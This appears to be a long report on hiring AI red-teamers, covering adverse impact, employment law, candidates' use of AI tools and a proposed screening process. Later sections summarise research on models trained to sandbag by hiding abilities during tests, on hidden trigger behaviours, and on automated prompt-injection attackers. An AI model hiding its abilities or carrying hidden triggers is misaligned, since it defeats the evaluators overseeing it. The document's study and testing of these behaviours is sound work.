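For decades, the trade-off was hardest with mental ability tests, which researchers thought were among the best predictors but had the largest gap. Sackett and colleagues describe two common compromises. An employer could give all its methods equal weight, which shrank the gap but reduced validity. Or it could set a very low pass mark on the mental ability test, which let more Black applicants through but lost most of the validity the test could add.

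The revised validity estimates make this trade-off much easier. In a set of six methods, the best weight for mental ability falls from 0.40 to 0.23, moving it from highest to fourth highest. The weight for questionnaires about candidates' past rises from 0.06 to 0.26, and the weight for integrity tests rises from 0.16 to 0.28.

Leaving out mental ability tests usually lowers validity only slightly, if at all, and *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, which examined the same six methods, found that it also substantially reduces adverse impact. An employer that uses all six methods loses a little validity by dropping the test, but one that uses only three, for example, can choose three that exclude it and on average lose almost none.

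Reaching an adverse impact ratio of 0.80 still requires some loss of validity, although less than researchers used to think. The study concludes that attention should shift from mental ability tests to the other methods.

For red teaming, the obvious method to examine is the challenge itself, but the study's six methods included neither work samples nor job knowledge tests. It therefore doesn't show how much validity would be lost by giving a challenge less weight. Public descriptions of red-teaming jobs don't mention general mental ability tests. An employer that never used one can't reduce adverse impact by dropping it, and its technical challenge may produce almost as large a gap between groups' scores.

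### Who takes the challenge

The four-fifths rule compares only people who applied. It misses anyone who was put off by the format or never heard of the contest, so a screen can satisfy the rule and still leave an employer with a team with very little diversity.

The best data on who enters these contests come from Wee and colleagues' survey of capture-the-flag contestants. About 5% were women, and 59% were white, 30% Asian and about 11% everyone else. About 71% reported competing in all-male teams, and only 4% in teams that were mostly or entirely female. The survey dates from 2016 and covers volunteers who received a $10 gift card, but an earlier survey of the same contest found similar proportions. AI contests may attract different people, since they don't require the same technical background.

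If a contest with 5% women offers interviews to its top ten, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is a woman, even if women do exactly as well as men. Better scoring would not change this. The organisers would need to attract more women, or the employer would need to recruit elsewhere too.

Contestants also may not be looking for work. Survey respondents mostly wanted to solve hard problems and improve their skills, and learning about careers came last among their reasons. First-time entrants cared more about careers than people who had returned for a third time or more (3.81 against 3.17 on a five-point scale). An employer that recruits only from the top of the leaderboard may therefore overlook some of the entrants most interested in a job.

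Unpaid time is a barrier for applicants as well as contestants. Irregular's take-home assignment lasts about five hours, so someone who applies to four similar firms gives up 20 hours. This is harder for people with children, a second job or long shifts. Women do more of the unpaid care in most countries, so a long assignment can produce a gap between men and women that is unrelated to skill. Paying candidates helps those who would otherwise lose wages, but it doesn't help parents who can't find the time. A shorter test would be easier for them to fit in, but somewhat less reliable.

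Familiarity with the tools also affects scores. A candidate who has spent a year attacking the newest models through paid accounts knows how they respond, while an equally able candidate may have used only free versions or live in a country where some AI services aren't available. Both would have the same access once hired, so part of the first candidate's lead would soon disappear. An employer can reduce this advantage by giving everyone an account and some practice time before the test.

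Challenges can still admit candidates whom other methods would reject. A CV filter, for example, might have rejected the lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original contest site. Whether a challenge widens or narrows the pool of candidates depends on the selection method it replaces.

### American law at the end of 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that intent isn't always necessary. The company had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to performance in the jobs concerned, and both of which excluded Black workers disproportionately. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Congress added it to the statute in 1991, and a case now has three steps:

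1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

A red-teaming employer would have the most trouble with the second step, because nobody has published evidence that a challenge predicts performance in this job. Its best defence would be the challenge's content, since a challenge that closely resembles the daily work is easier to justify than a puzzle that covers one part of it.

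In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, moved to close pending complaints that relied only on this form of liability.

The Justice Department went further in June 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion treats aptitude tests and similar procedures as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Applicants would have to prove that the test itself caused the gap and that an alternative would work equally well at no greater cost. The opinion also objects that the Guidelines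 are burdensome. They list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test scores with job performance.

On this reading, almost any red-teaming challenge would be lawful. But the opinion guides federal agencies and doesn't bind the courts. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former equal-employment officials reply that Supreme Court precedent allows enforcement of the disparate-impact provisions as written, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The statute supports them on at least one point. It requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is.

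Federal agencies are moving to withdraw the Guidelines. OPM, the agency that manages the federal workforce, removed them from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that tests be job-related. The law firm NT Lakis dates that change to 31 July 2026 and expects it to have limited effect on private employers. The EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree, but the agency appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

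Rescinding the Uniform Guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule's official status but leave Title VII unchanged. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability would remain. A rejected applicant could still file a complaint with the EEOC, obtain permission to sue and go to court without the agency's support. However, Title VII doesn't cover people applying to work as independent contractors, and it exempts employers with fewer than 15 employees.

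States can also enforce their own laws. California prohibits employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact, and its rules expressly cover automated hiring tools. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect. The Illinois law could affect an employer that uses a language model to grade applications, as Anthropic did for its test of filters.

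Employers can also break the law by trying to avoid adverse impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did best. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case. Since 1991, federal law has also prohibited employers from adjusting scores or setting different pass marks by race or sex.

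The Office of Legal Counsel would extend this risk to neutral changes made to alter the racial balance, which could include choosing Pareto-optimal weights to shrink a racial gap. The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). An employer faces less legal risk if it sets the content, weights and pass mark before seeing anyone's results and can justify them by the needs of the job.

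Keeping records still makes sense. The experts Maurer (2026) consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* advise against abandoning adverse-impact analysis or validation studies. An employer without demographic data can't tell whether its hiring has an adverse impact, and would have little to offer in its defence if an applicant sued.

### British and European law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 calls its equivalent of adverse impact indirect discrimination. An employer breaks the law if it applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as age or disability, at a particular disadvantage, and the employer can't show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act has no four-fifths threshold.

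In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a skills test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the white rate, and candidates aged 35 or over at about 37% of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody knew why, and the court ruled that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, though the employer could still try to justify the test. An employer whose jailbreak puzzle produced a similar gap would therefore need a good reason for using it, even if the cause was unknown.

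British employers must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. In another case from 2017, an appeal tribunal found against the Government Legal Service, which had required an applicant with Asperger's syndrome to take a multiple-choice situational judgement test. The applicant had asked to give short written answers instead. A timed puzzle that allows only one format could face the same objection.

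European Union directives define indirect discrimination in much the same way and require the employer's means to be appropriate and necessary. The EU's AI Act also classes AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An employer that uses an AI judge to score its red-teaming challenge therefore has to consider the judge as well as the test.

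## Candidates who use AI tools or leaked answers

Employers can use AI to mark a challenge, and candidates can use it to solve one. Help from AI or from another person adds a third part to a candidate's score:

score = own skill + effect of the help + luck

Help can change the ranking when only some candidates have it or when some gain more from it than others. Suppose a test measures skill perfectly, 20 of 100 candidates have secret help worth 1.5 standard deviations, and the employer takes the ten highest scorers. On average, about seven of the ten places go to candidates who had help, and the average skill of the ten falls from 1.75 to about 1.35 standard deviations above the average for all candidates. The damage is greater if the help does the whole task, because a novice and an expert who both use it that way get the same score.

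### Leaks, hidden assistants and permitted tools

Published solutions most affect puzzles with a fixed answer, such as a secret string, because anyone can share the answer in one message. An employer can give each candidate a different string, but someone who has read how the puzzle works can still solve it in minutes. Coaching on how models fail may improve both a candidate's score and their later work, while a walkthrough of last month's test improves only the score.

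Keeping a challenge secret also protects it less than it used to. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, the security firm OtterSec complains that a written solution is now in effect available as soon as a challenge comes out, because a language model can produce one.

Undisclosed use of AI has grown quickly, by applicants' own accounts. *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments* (Robie, Wingate and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thousands of real applicants who had taken a standard hiring test. *What's an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?* (Dobson, 2026) reports that fewer than 3% of these applicants admitted using generative AI in 2024, compared with over 23% in 2025. Among those who first read a warning that the employer prohibited AI and might review their answers, about 10% admitted using it. The warning may have discouraged applicants from admitting AI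 use as well as from using AI. The 2024 figure also looks low, because up to 19% of applicants that year reported using AI together with tools such as search engines.

It is less clear that this use has distorted results. Robie and colleagues found no systematic relationship between using AI and applicants' scores for job fit. Dabdoub and Pool, in *Testing After ChatGPT*, found almost no change in applicants' average scores on two reasoning tests and a personality test after ChatGPT's release. But gains by a few applicants could barely change the average and still affect who is selected. If 5% of applicants each gained one standard deviation, the average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, but those applicants would take about 18% of the places at an employer that selected the top tenth.

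These results offer little reassurance to employers hiring red-teamers, because AI agents are much better at hacking challenges than chatbots were when most of this testing took place. Louis Hickman, a psychologist quoted in Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), expects few if any unsupervised tests to remain safe from this kind of cheating.

Using AI with permission is different, since it is part of the job. UK AISI's red teamers build automated attack methods, and a test that bans such tools measures performance in conditions candidates will rarely meet at work. If the employer allows them, the score reflects the candidate and the tools together, which is roughly what the employer will get. Employers do need to make the rules clear, and Radman, writing for the University of Waterloo, advises them to set expectations about AI early. Without a stated rule,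 an honest candidate may work alone and lose to someone who assumed AI was allowed.

### How much automation helped on Crucible

Crucible is a free site, run by the company Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges, treating each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the cases where they automated at least some of the work, and in 47.6% of the cases where they did everything by hand. Only 347 cases involved automation. The paper describes this as 5.2% of users, but its totals imply 5.2% of cases.

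The gap of 22 percentage points doesn't show how much automation helps, because users chose whether to automate. Those who automated could program and may also have known more about language models. They had also decided the challenge was worth the effort, while the manual group included everyone who tried a few prompts and left.

The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. They first labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. The number of requests was also the strongest signal in the program they trained to classify the rest. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between persistent and casual people.

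The difficulty of the challenges explains little of the gap in success rates between automated and manual attempts. The researchers suspected that users automate more on hard challenges, where automation helps more. But if the 347 automated cases had succeeded at the manual rate for the same challenges, users would have solved about 48% of them, almost exactly the manual average. Users who automated did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, although many of these comparisons include only a few people.

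The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because someone who solves a challenge by hand in two minutes won't write a script for it, so the manual group gets most of the quick successes. A fair comparison would randomly assign people of similar skill to work with or without automation. Until someone runs one, an employer that doesn't know which candidates used automation can't tell whether a higher Crucible score reflects better judgement, a script or more patience.

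### What AI agents can now solve

Much of the automation on Crucible used scripts to try many variations of an attack, and an AI agent can write such a script itself. In mid-2025, *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 70 Crucible challenges, with the same starting materials that people receive. The best agent solved 43. It usually took minutes, while people took hours or days, but the human times include sleep and days away from the task.

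Agents have improved a great deal since then. The research organisation RAND gave people a set of capture-the-flag challenges, eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. The participants, who included technical users with some security background, almost never solved the harder challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

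AI agents have changed public contests too. *The CTF scene is dead* (Kabir, 2026) describes how a capture-the-flag team can start an agent on every challenge, wait an hour and then work on whatever is left. Rankings now depend partly on how much a team can spend on agents. Kabir, who played for one of the world's top ten teams until the end of 2025, considers rankings a worse basis for recruiting than before. This is one competitor's opinion, but RAND's results make it plausible.

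Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* is the most detailed account from an employer. Hume designed a take-home test for hiring Anthropic's performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Over 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024. They had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip, and Anthropic explicitly allowed them to use AI. Hume reports that the first batch's top scorer did excellent work soon after joining, and that several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate degrees.

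By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude. A new model, Claude Opus 4, then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume started a second version of the test at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the time limit to two hours. This version worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 passed it in under an hour and, by the end of the two hours, matched the best score any person had achieved in that time.

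Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. He rejected this partly because a ban would be hard to enforce, and partly because people at Anthropic still contribute a lot while using AI, so a test ought to be able to detect that contribution. Others suggested requiring candidates to do substantially better than Claude alone. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and by then Claude is so far ahead that their best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

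Hume next tried a harder problem taken from real work, and Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had faced similar problems and written about them. The third version uses strange puzzles with a tiny set of instructions, unlike anything candidates would do at work. Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, but gives no figure and no later job ratings.

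This is a problem for work samples, because the more a test resembles common work, the more examples of it AI models have been trained on. A jailbreak challenge based on well-known attacks has the same weakness.

### What an employer can do

With **supervision**, a score again reflects what a candidate can do unaided, and supervision doesn't require a test centre. *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) compared 902 candidates an organisation supervised by camera at home with 891 it tested on site. Scores on reasoning tests and case exercises did not differ, and candidates considered the two settings equally fair. By contrast, an earlier meta-analysis cited in the paper found that, even before chatbots became popular, reasoning scores in high-stakes settings were 0.27 standard deviations higher without supervision.

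Supervision reduces validity mainly by excluding slow, exploratory work, since nobody can watch a candidate for the full 72 hours that Silent Signal allows. A fixed appointment is also harder for people who work shifts or care for someone, but supervision removes the advantage of candidates who can afford better AI tools.

**Fresh tasks** defeat leaked answers but do little against agents. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months." Constantly rewriting tasks takes skilled staff time, and candidates who face different tasks are hard to compare fairly. Kabir finds that tasks made strange enough to defeat AI often come down to guesswork, and puzzles like Hume's, which were inspired by a series of programming games, may favour people who play those games.

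**An interview about the work** can show whether the candidate understands a submission, even if a person or tool other than the candidate produced it. Silent Signal already goes through each report line by line. The interviewer can ask why the candidate abandoned one approach, what would happen if the target changed, and which finding they trust least. Structured interviews have a good record in other jobs, and using one here would keep candidates' answers comparable.

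Interviews take up staff time. Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026) reports that more than half of the employers in a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse had added another human interview, and that this slows hiring. Recorded interviews, in which candidates answer questions alone on video or audio, are a poor way to save that time. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology* found in a field experiment that adding such a stage deterred 44% to 53% of applicants from continuing.

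Interviewers should test understanding rather than try to detect AI from how someone speaks. A recruiter in Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) looks for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but a nervous candidate or one speaking a second language may show all three. Mistaken suspicion already seems common. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) cites a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI.

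**Allowing AI openly and setting harder tasks** is closest to the job and needs no policing. Some contests are moving this way. UC Santa Barbara's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) describes a student competition that added challenges built around AI agents. However, candidates who spend more on AI tools may gain an advantage. The Irish Times' *The AI arms race in hiring is a huge mess for everyone* (2025) reports a survey of 1,500 jobseekers in which 31% of men and 18% of women used a paid AI tool, though the company behind the survey has an interest in the result because it sells a test it markets as ChatGPT-proof. Employers can remove this advantage by providing the accounts and setting the same spending limit for every candidate.

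### A candidate who understands little but directs an agent well

Suppose a candidate submits an excellent set of findings, all produced by an agent, and can't explain any of them. This person would fail a supervised test without AI but pass an open test with top marks. Fresh tasks would make no difference as long as the agent could solve them. An interview would expose the lack of understanding, but the employer would still have to decide whether it matters.

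The strongest reason to hire this candidate is that results are what count, and nobody expects a driver to understand the engine. But the employer already has access to the agent. What it needs to know is how much the candidate adds:

candidate's contribution = result with the agent − result of the agent alone

where both have the same tools, time and budget. On ordinary capture-the-flag tasks the contribution may be close to zero, since RAND's researchers solved every challenge with prompts that needed no expertise. Kabir makes a similar point, that most of the software for coordinating agents in contests is free or easy to produce with AI, so a high ranking isn't even good evidence of skill with AI.

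On harder tasks, directing an agent well may require the understanding that this candidate lacks. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked on Hume's second test, it stopped where most people did, at an apparent hard limit. It found the trick after Hume told it what score was possible, which Hume could do only from knowing the problem. Someone without that knowledge could have urged the agent to continue, but would have had no reason to think a better answer existed.

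The candidate would also be a danger in any role that involves vouching for findings, because an agent's false report can look as convincing as a real one and this person would pass on both. If they clearly contribute something, an employer could reasonably hire them to run automated tests under someone who checks the output, but shouldn't hire them to do the checking.

### What to measure when much of the attacking is automated

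Automated attackers now outperform people on at least some red-teaming tasks. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models and uses only internally. In a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The announcement doesn't give the number of tries each side had, and a difference there could explain some of the gap. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a new class of attack, so people are no longer the only source of new attacks.

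A hiring test that rewards the number of successful attacks therefore measures the part of the job that is easiest for employers to automate. Most challenges give too little weight to two other parts.

One is designing tests. For each of GPT-Red's training scenarios, OpenAI had to specify what the attacker could control and what counted as success. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* finds that automation is useful when an exercise has clear limits, but that deciding what counts as a failure or a harm remains subjective and often requires specialists. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) similarly reports that contest puzzles suit language models especially well, but that the models still need guidance from experienced practitioners in client assessments. Test design is hard to score because it has no answer key, so an employer would need experts to rate each candidate's plan.

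The other is checking automated findings, which is much easier to score. Suppose an agent reports 500 flaws, of which 50 are real, and two reviewers each accept 45 of the real ones. If the first also accepts 10% of the false reports, 45 of the 90 findings that reviewer accepts will be wrong. If the second accepts only 2% of the false reports, 9 of the 54 will be wrong. An employer can measure this difference by giving candidates findings it already knows to be true or false. Checking also includes rerunning attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) points out that a success rate from one session may not be reproducible.

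Candidates could use AI for this exercise too, so it would be most informative if it included findings that AI judges often get wrong, such as answers that comply with a dangerous request but contain a mistake that makes them useless.

Attacking by hand still matters, and automation may make the best human attackers more valuable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and one version now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The remaining weaknesses are more likely to be ones that GPT-Red doesn't test for, and OpenAI still uses human and outside testers alongside it. The most useful hire for this work is someone who finds what the automated attacker missed. An employer could test for this with targets that have already withstood an automated attack, but most candidates would find nothing in a few hours, so the test would barely distinguish between them.

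## Building a screen and checking that it works

Suppose an AI developer has 50 applicants for five general red-teaming jobs and can test everyone briefly but only a few people at length. The table shows one way to do this. No employer seems to have published results for this combination, so the case for it depends on evidence about its separate parts.

| Stage | Candidates | Time each | What it mainly tests |
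|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short tasks | 50 | 2 hours | Choosing what to test, eliciting failures, judging severity, reporting |
| Planted-flaw task | 50 | 1 hour | Harm recognition |
| Attack on a small system, with a written report | 20 | 4 hours, paid | Eliciting failures, reporting |
| Structured interview about the report | 20 | 1 hour | Understanding, judging severity |
| Trial | 8 | 1 week, paid | The whole job |

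### From the job to the tasks

The employer starts by analysing the job. It asks its testers, and the people who act on their reports, to list the tasks and rate how much each one matters. It also collects recent cases, both findings that led to a fix and harms that the team missed. If most of the missed harms were bad medical advice, the screen needs more tasks on medicine and fewer on jailbreaks.

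In the short tasks, candidates choose what to test in a new product, get an unfamiliar model to fail, rank findings by severity, and turn an untidy log into a report that someone else could use to reproduce the findings. They do each kind of task twice, in different harm areas, so that nobody's score depends on knowing one field. When candidates have to get past a model's safeguards, the safeguards protect something harmless, so nobody produces dangerous material.

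All 50 applicants take these tasks, because qualifications are a weak guide to who is good at finding flaws. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, studied editors' quality ratings of 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for a medical journal. Academic rank, training in statistics and most other qualifications did not predict who wrote good reviews. In penetration testing, Silent Signal found that two thirds of the applicants who held a respected hacking certificate and submitted a report did not complete a central part of its challenge.

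Eight tasks aren't enough to reliably pick the best five of 50 people. Buser and colleagues cite the usual advice that a test should have a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, if someone could lose a job over the result. The employer therefore uses the first two stages only to choose 20 people for a closer look.

### The planted-flaw task

Candidates read 40 outputs from AI systems and mark each one as harmful or harmless. The assessor knows that 20 are harmful and the other 20 only look harmful. For example, a confident recommendation for an operation the patient doesn't need would be harmful, while a gruesome scene from a crime novel would be harmless.

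The employer could build the task as follows:

1. Specialists collect or write the outputs, and note for each harmful one what the harm is.
2. They make some of the outputs in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the dose of a drug. Hardmeier and colleagues did this in their test for airport screeners, which shows every bag once with a weapon and once without. Someone who flags everything about drugs then gains nothing.
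3. Two other specialists label the outputs without seeing the answers, and the employer drops any output on which they disagree.
4. Some current staff take the test, and the employer drops outputs that everyone gets right.

The flaws also have to look natural, because a candidate who can spot the editing can find them without recognising the harm. Buser and colleagues mention a study in which airport screeners thought about a third of the projected threats looked unrealistic.

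Each answer has one of four outcomes. A candidate can flag a harmful output (a hit) or overlook it (a miss), and can flag a harmless output (a false alarm) or correctly leave it alone. Suppose two candidates, Cara and Dan, get these results:

| | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 20 | 18 | 14 |
| False alarms, out of 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Correct answers, out of 40 | 26 | 32 |
| Hit rate minus false alarm rate | 0.30 | 0.60 |
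| A′ | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Cara would win on hits alone, but so would anyone who flagged all 40 outputs. Subtracting the false alarm rate removes this advantage, because a person who guesses scores about zero however often they say "harmful". Hardmeier and colleagues used a measure called A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. If *H* is the hit rate and *F* is a lower false alarm rate, then

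A′ = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / (4*H*(1 − *F*))

Dan is better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, but he missed six harms and Cara missed two. Some of that difference may be due to caution rather than ability, and clear instructions can change how cautious people are. Hardmeier and colleagues also asked candidates how sure they were of each answer. An employer can use such ratings to estimate how many harms Dan would catch if told to flag anything doubtful.

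Forty outputs is still a small sample. Two equally able candidates would differ by as much as Cara and Dan about 9% of the time, so the employer should treat the result as one part of the total score.

An experiment on medical peer reviewers gives a rough idea of how well such a task separates people. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to about 600 reviewers, who found an average of 2.6. For one of the papers, *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally likely to spot each error, the standard deviation would have been only about 1.4. Applying a standard formula to these figures gives a reliability of roughly 0.55, which is good for nine errors in a single paper. Some of the differences between reviewers may reflect how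 long they spent on the review.

OpenAI has used planted flaws to compare code reviewers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. Other contractors and AI models then reviewed the code. Raters scored whether each review caught the planted bug and, separately, whether it reported imaginary bugs or trivial complaints. Longer reviews from the models tended to catch more bugs but also report more imaginary ones, so either score alone would have been misleading.

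The contractors had instructions to check that an AI reviewer missed each bug in at least one of three tries, which made the bugs subtler. An employer could do the same to keep its task from being too easy for AI. But even in 2024, the AI models caught many more of the planted bugs than the paid reviewers did, so candidates should take this part under supervision.

The task is better for comparing candidates than for forecasting how many real flaws each will catch. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe and harder to spot than bugs that people had caught in ordinary work. Harmful outputs are also much rarer at work than in a test where they make up half the items, and people are more likely to miss rare things.

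### Hidden flaws trained into a model

A more ambitious version hides the flaw in a model's behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

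A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the two sandbagging models among five. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. Given 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly. Counting only the sandbagging models caught would have given the team 50% for its first attempt and hidden its main problem, the false positives.

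The exercise involved one investigating team and was deliberately hard, so it can't show how much individuals differ. But its scoring rules would work in a hiring test. The investigators had to state how confident they were that each model was sandbagging. To win, they needed to be at least 90% confident for every sandbagging model and no more than 50% for every harmless one, and to give evidence that a referee found clear.

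AI investigators make false accusations too. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on answers from models, some of which had no hidden quirk. When the models' instructions forbade them to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared an ordinary model in only 8% of tries. It usually concluded that the model had a hidden goal of keeping users engaged. Under two other sets of instructions, it cleared the same model about half the time. People may also invent a flaw if they expect one, so candidates should know that some models may be clean.

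The difficulty of such a task depends heavily on how the employer plants the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tested an AI investigator on them. With ordinary chat access and ten guesses, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best extra tool, it succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents about the behaviour. Models trained on example conversations were much harder. A candidate could therefore score very well or very badly because of a training method unrelated to real flaws.

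The flaw may also fail to appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed, so a candidate who reported nothing unusual about the other six might have been right.

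Searches like these take far too long to run with 50 applicants, but an easy version fits into the trial week. Each of the eight finalists could get one model with a planted flaw and one without. The employer should train these models itself, because the 14 AuditBench behaviours are public.

### Flaws that nobody planted

With an answer key, candidates get no credit for finding something the assessor did not foresee. In the task with 40 outputs, the best candidate might notice that an answer labeled harmless in the key gives dangerous advice to pregnant women, and would lose a point for flagging it.

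A 2023 contest to find hidden triggers in language models had a similar problem. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), the best entries recovered only about 16% of the triggers that the organisers had planted, roughly as many as a simple method based on random sampling. Entrants could much more easily find other inputs that produced the same bad outputs. Those inputs were real weaknesses but didn't count as planted triggers.

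Organisers can instead score a finding by its effect. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest in which 12 entries each proposed a trigger for five models, and the organisers measured how harmful the models' answers became. An entrant could do well with a trigger that nobody had planted, though some teams came very close to the planted ones.

An employer can leave space on the answer sheet for other concerns and have two specialists rate them. Silent Signal left outdated software in its challenge partly to see whether anyone would use it inventively. In nine years, one candidate did, and the company immediately invited them to an interview. Such discoveries are too rare to be useful for ranking 50 people, so they work better as a second route to the interview than as a large part of the score.

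### Reports, interviews and the trial

The 20 remaining candidates each spend four hours attacking a small system and write a report. They all get the same system, AI tools and spending limit. Someone outside the hiring team removes the names, and two raters score each report on separate scales for real findings, false findings, severity and clarity.

In a study by McAleese and colleagues, contractors rated code reviews without knowing who had written them, and agreed more when they had a description of the planted bug. They scored four reviews of the same code side by side, because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison. An employer can likewise give raters a list of the known flaws and have them read several reports together.

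False findings should be scored on their own scale because they are common. Many of Silent Signal's applicants reported a serious memory flaw only because the website had returned an error message, and the firm began to reject people for this alone.

In the interview, two people ask every candidate the same questions about their report and score each answer against written examples of poor, fair and good answers. The interviewers don't see the earlier scores. They could ask how the client should fix the most serious flaw and how the candidate would check that the fix had worked. Silent Signal found that talking about fixes revealed how well people understood the technology.

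Another question should be outside the candidate's field, and candidates should get full marks for saying so and naming the kind of expert they would ask. In almost every interview at Silent Signal, candidates started talking about technical subjects they clearly didn't understand.

The eight best then work with the team for a paid week. This is the only stage that shows how someone works on an ordinary day, although people probably still try harder than usual. Smith reports that job trials had an average validity of 0.44 for entry-level jobs in Hunter and Hunter's 1984 analysis. The same analysis gave 0.54 for work samples, an estimate that later fell to 0.33, so 0.44 may also be too high. Many people who already have a job can't do a full week, so the employer should let them spread the hours over a month.

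Before anyone applies, the employer decides how much each stage counts. It later adds up the scores and hires the top five. It also checks the pass rates of different groups after every stage.

### What a moderately valid screen buys

If performance follows a straight line on test scores, then

average performance of those hired = validity × their average test score

with both in standard deviations above the average applicant. The top tenth of a large group has an average test score of 1.75. At a validity of 0.33, the people hired therefore perform 0.58 standard deviations better, on average, than people hired at random. For exactly five out of 50 the figure is slightly lower, about 0.56.

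| Validity | Hiring the top 10% | Hiring the top 20% | Hiring the top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

The number of applicants matters as much as the test. Selecting the top tenth of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.20 produces a larger gain than selecting the top half on a test with a validity of 0.33. The bottom row uses the validity calculated earlier for a work sample combined with a structured interview.

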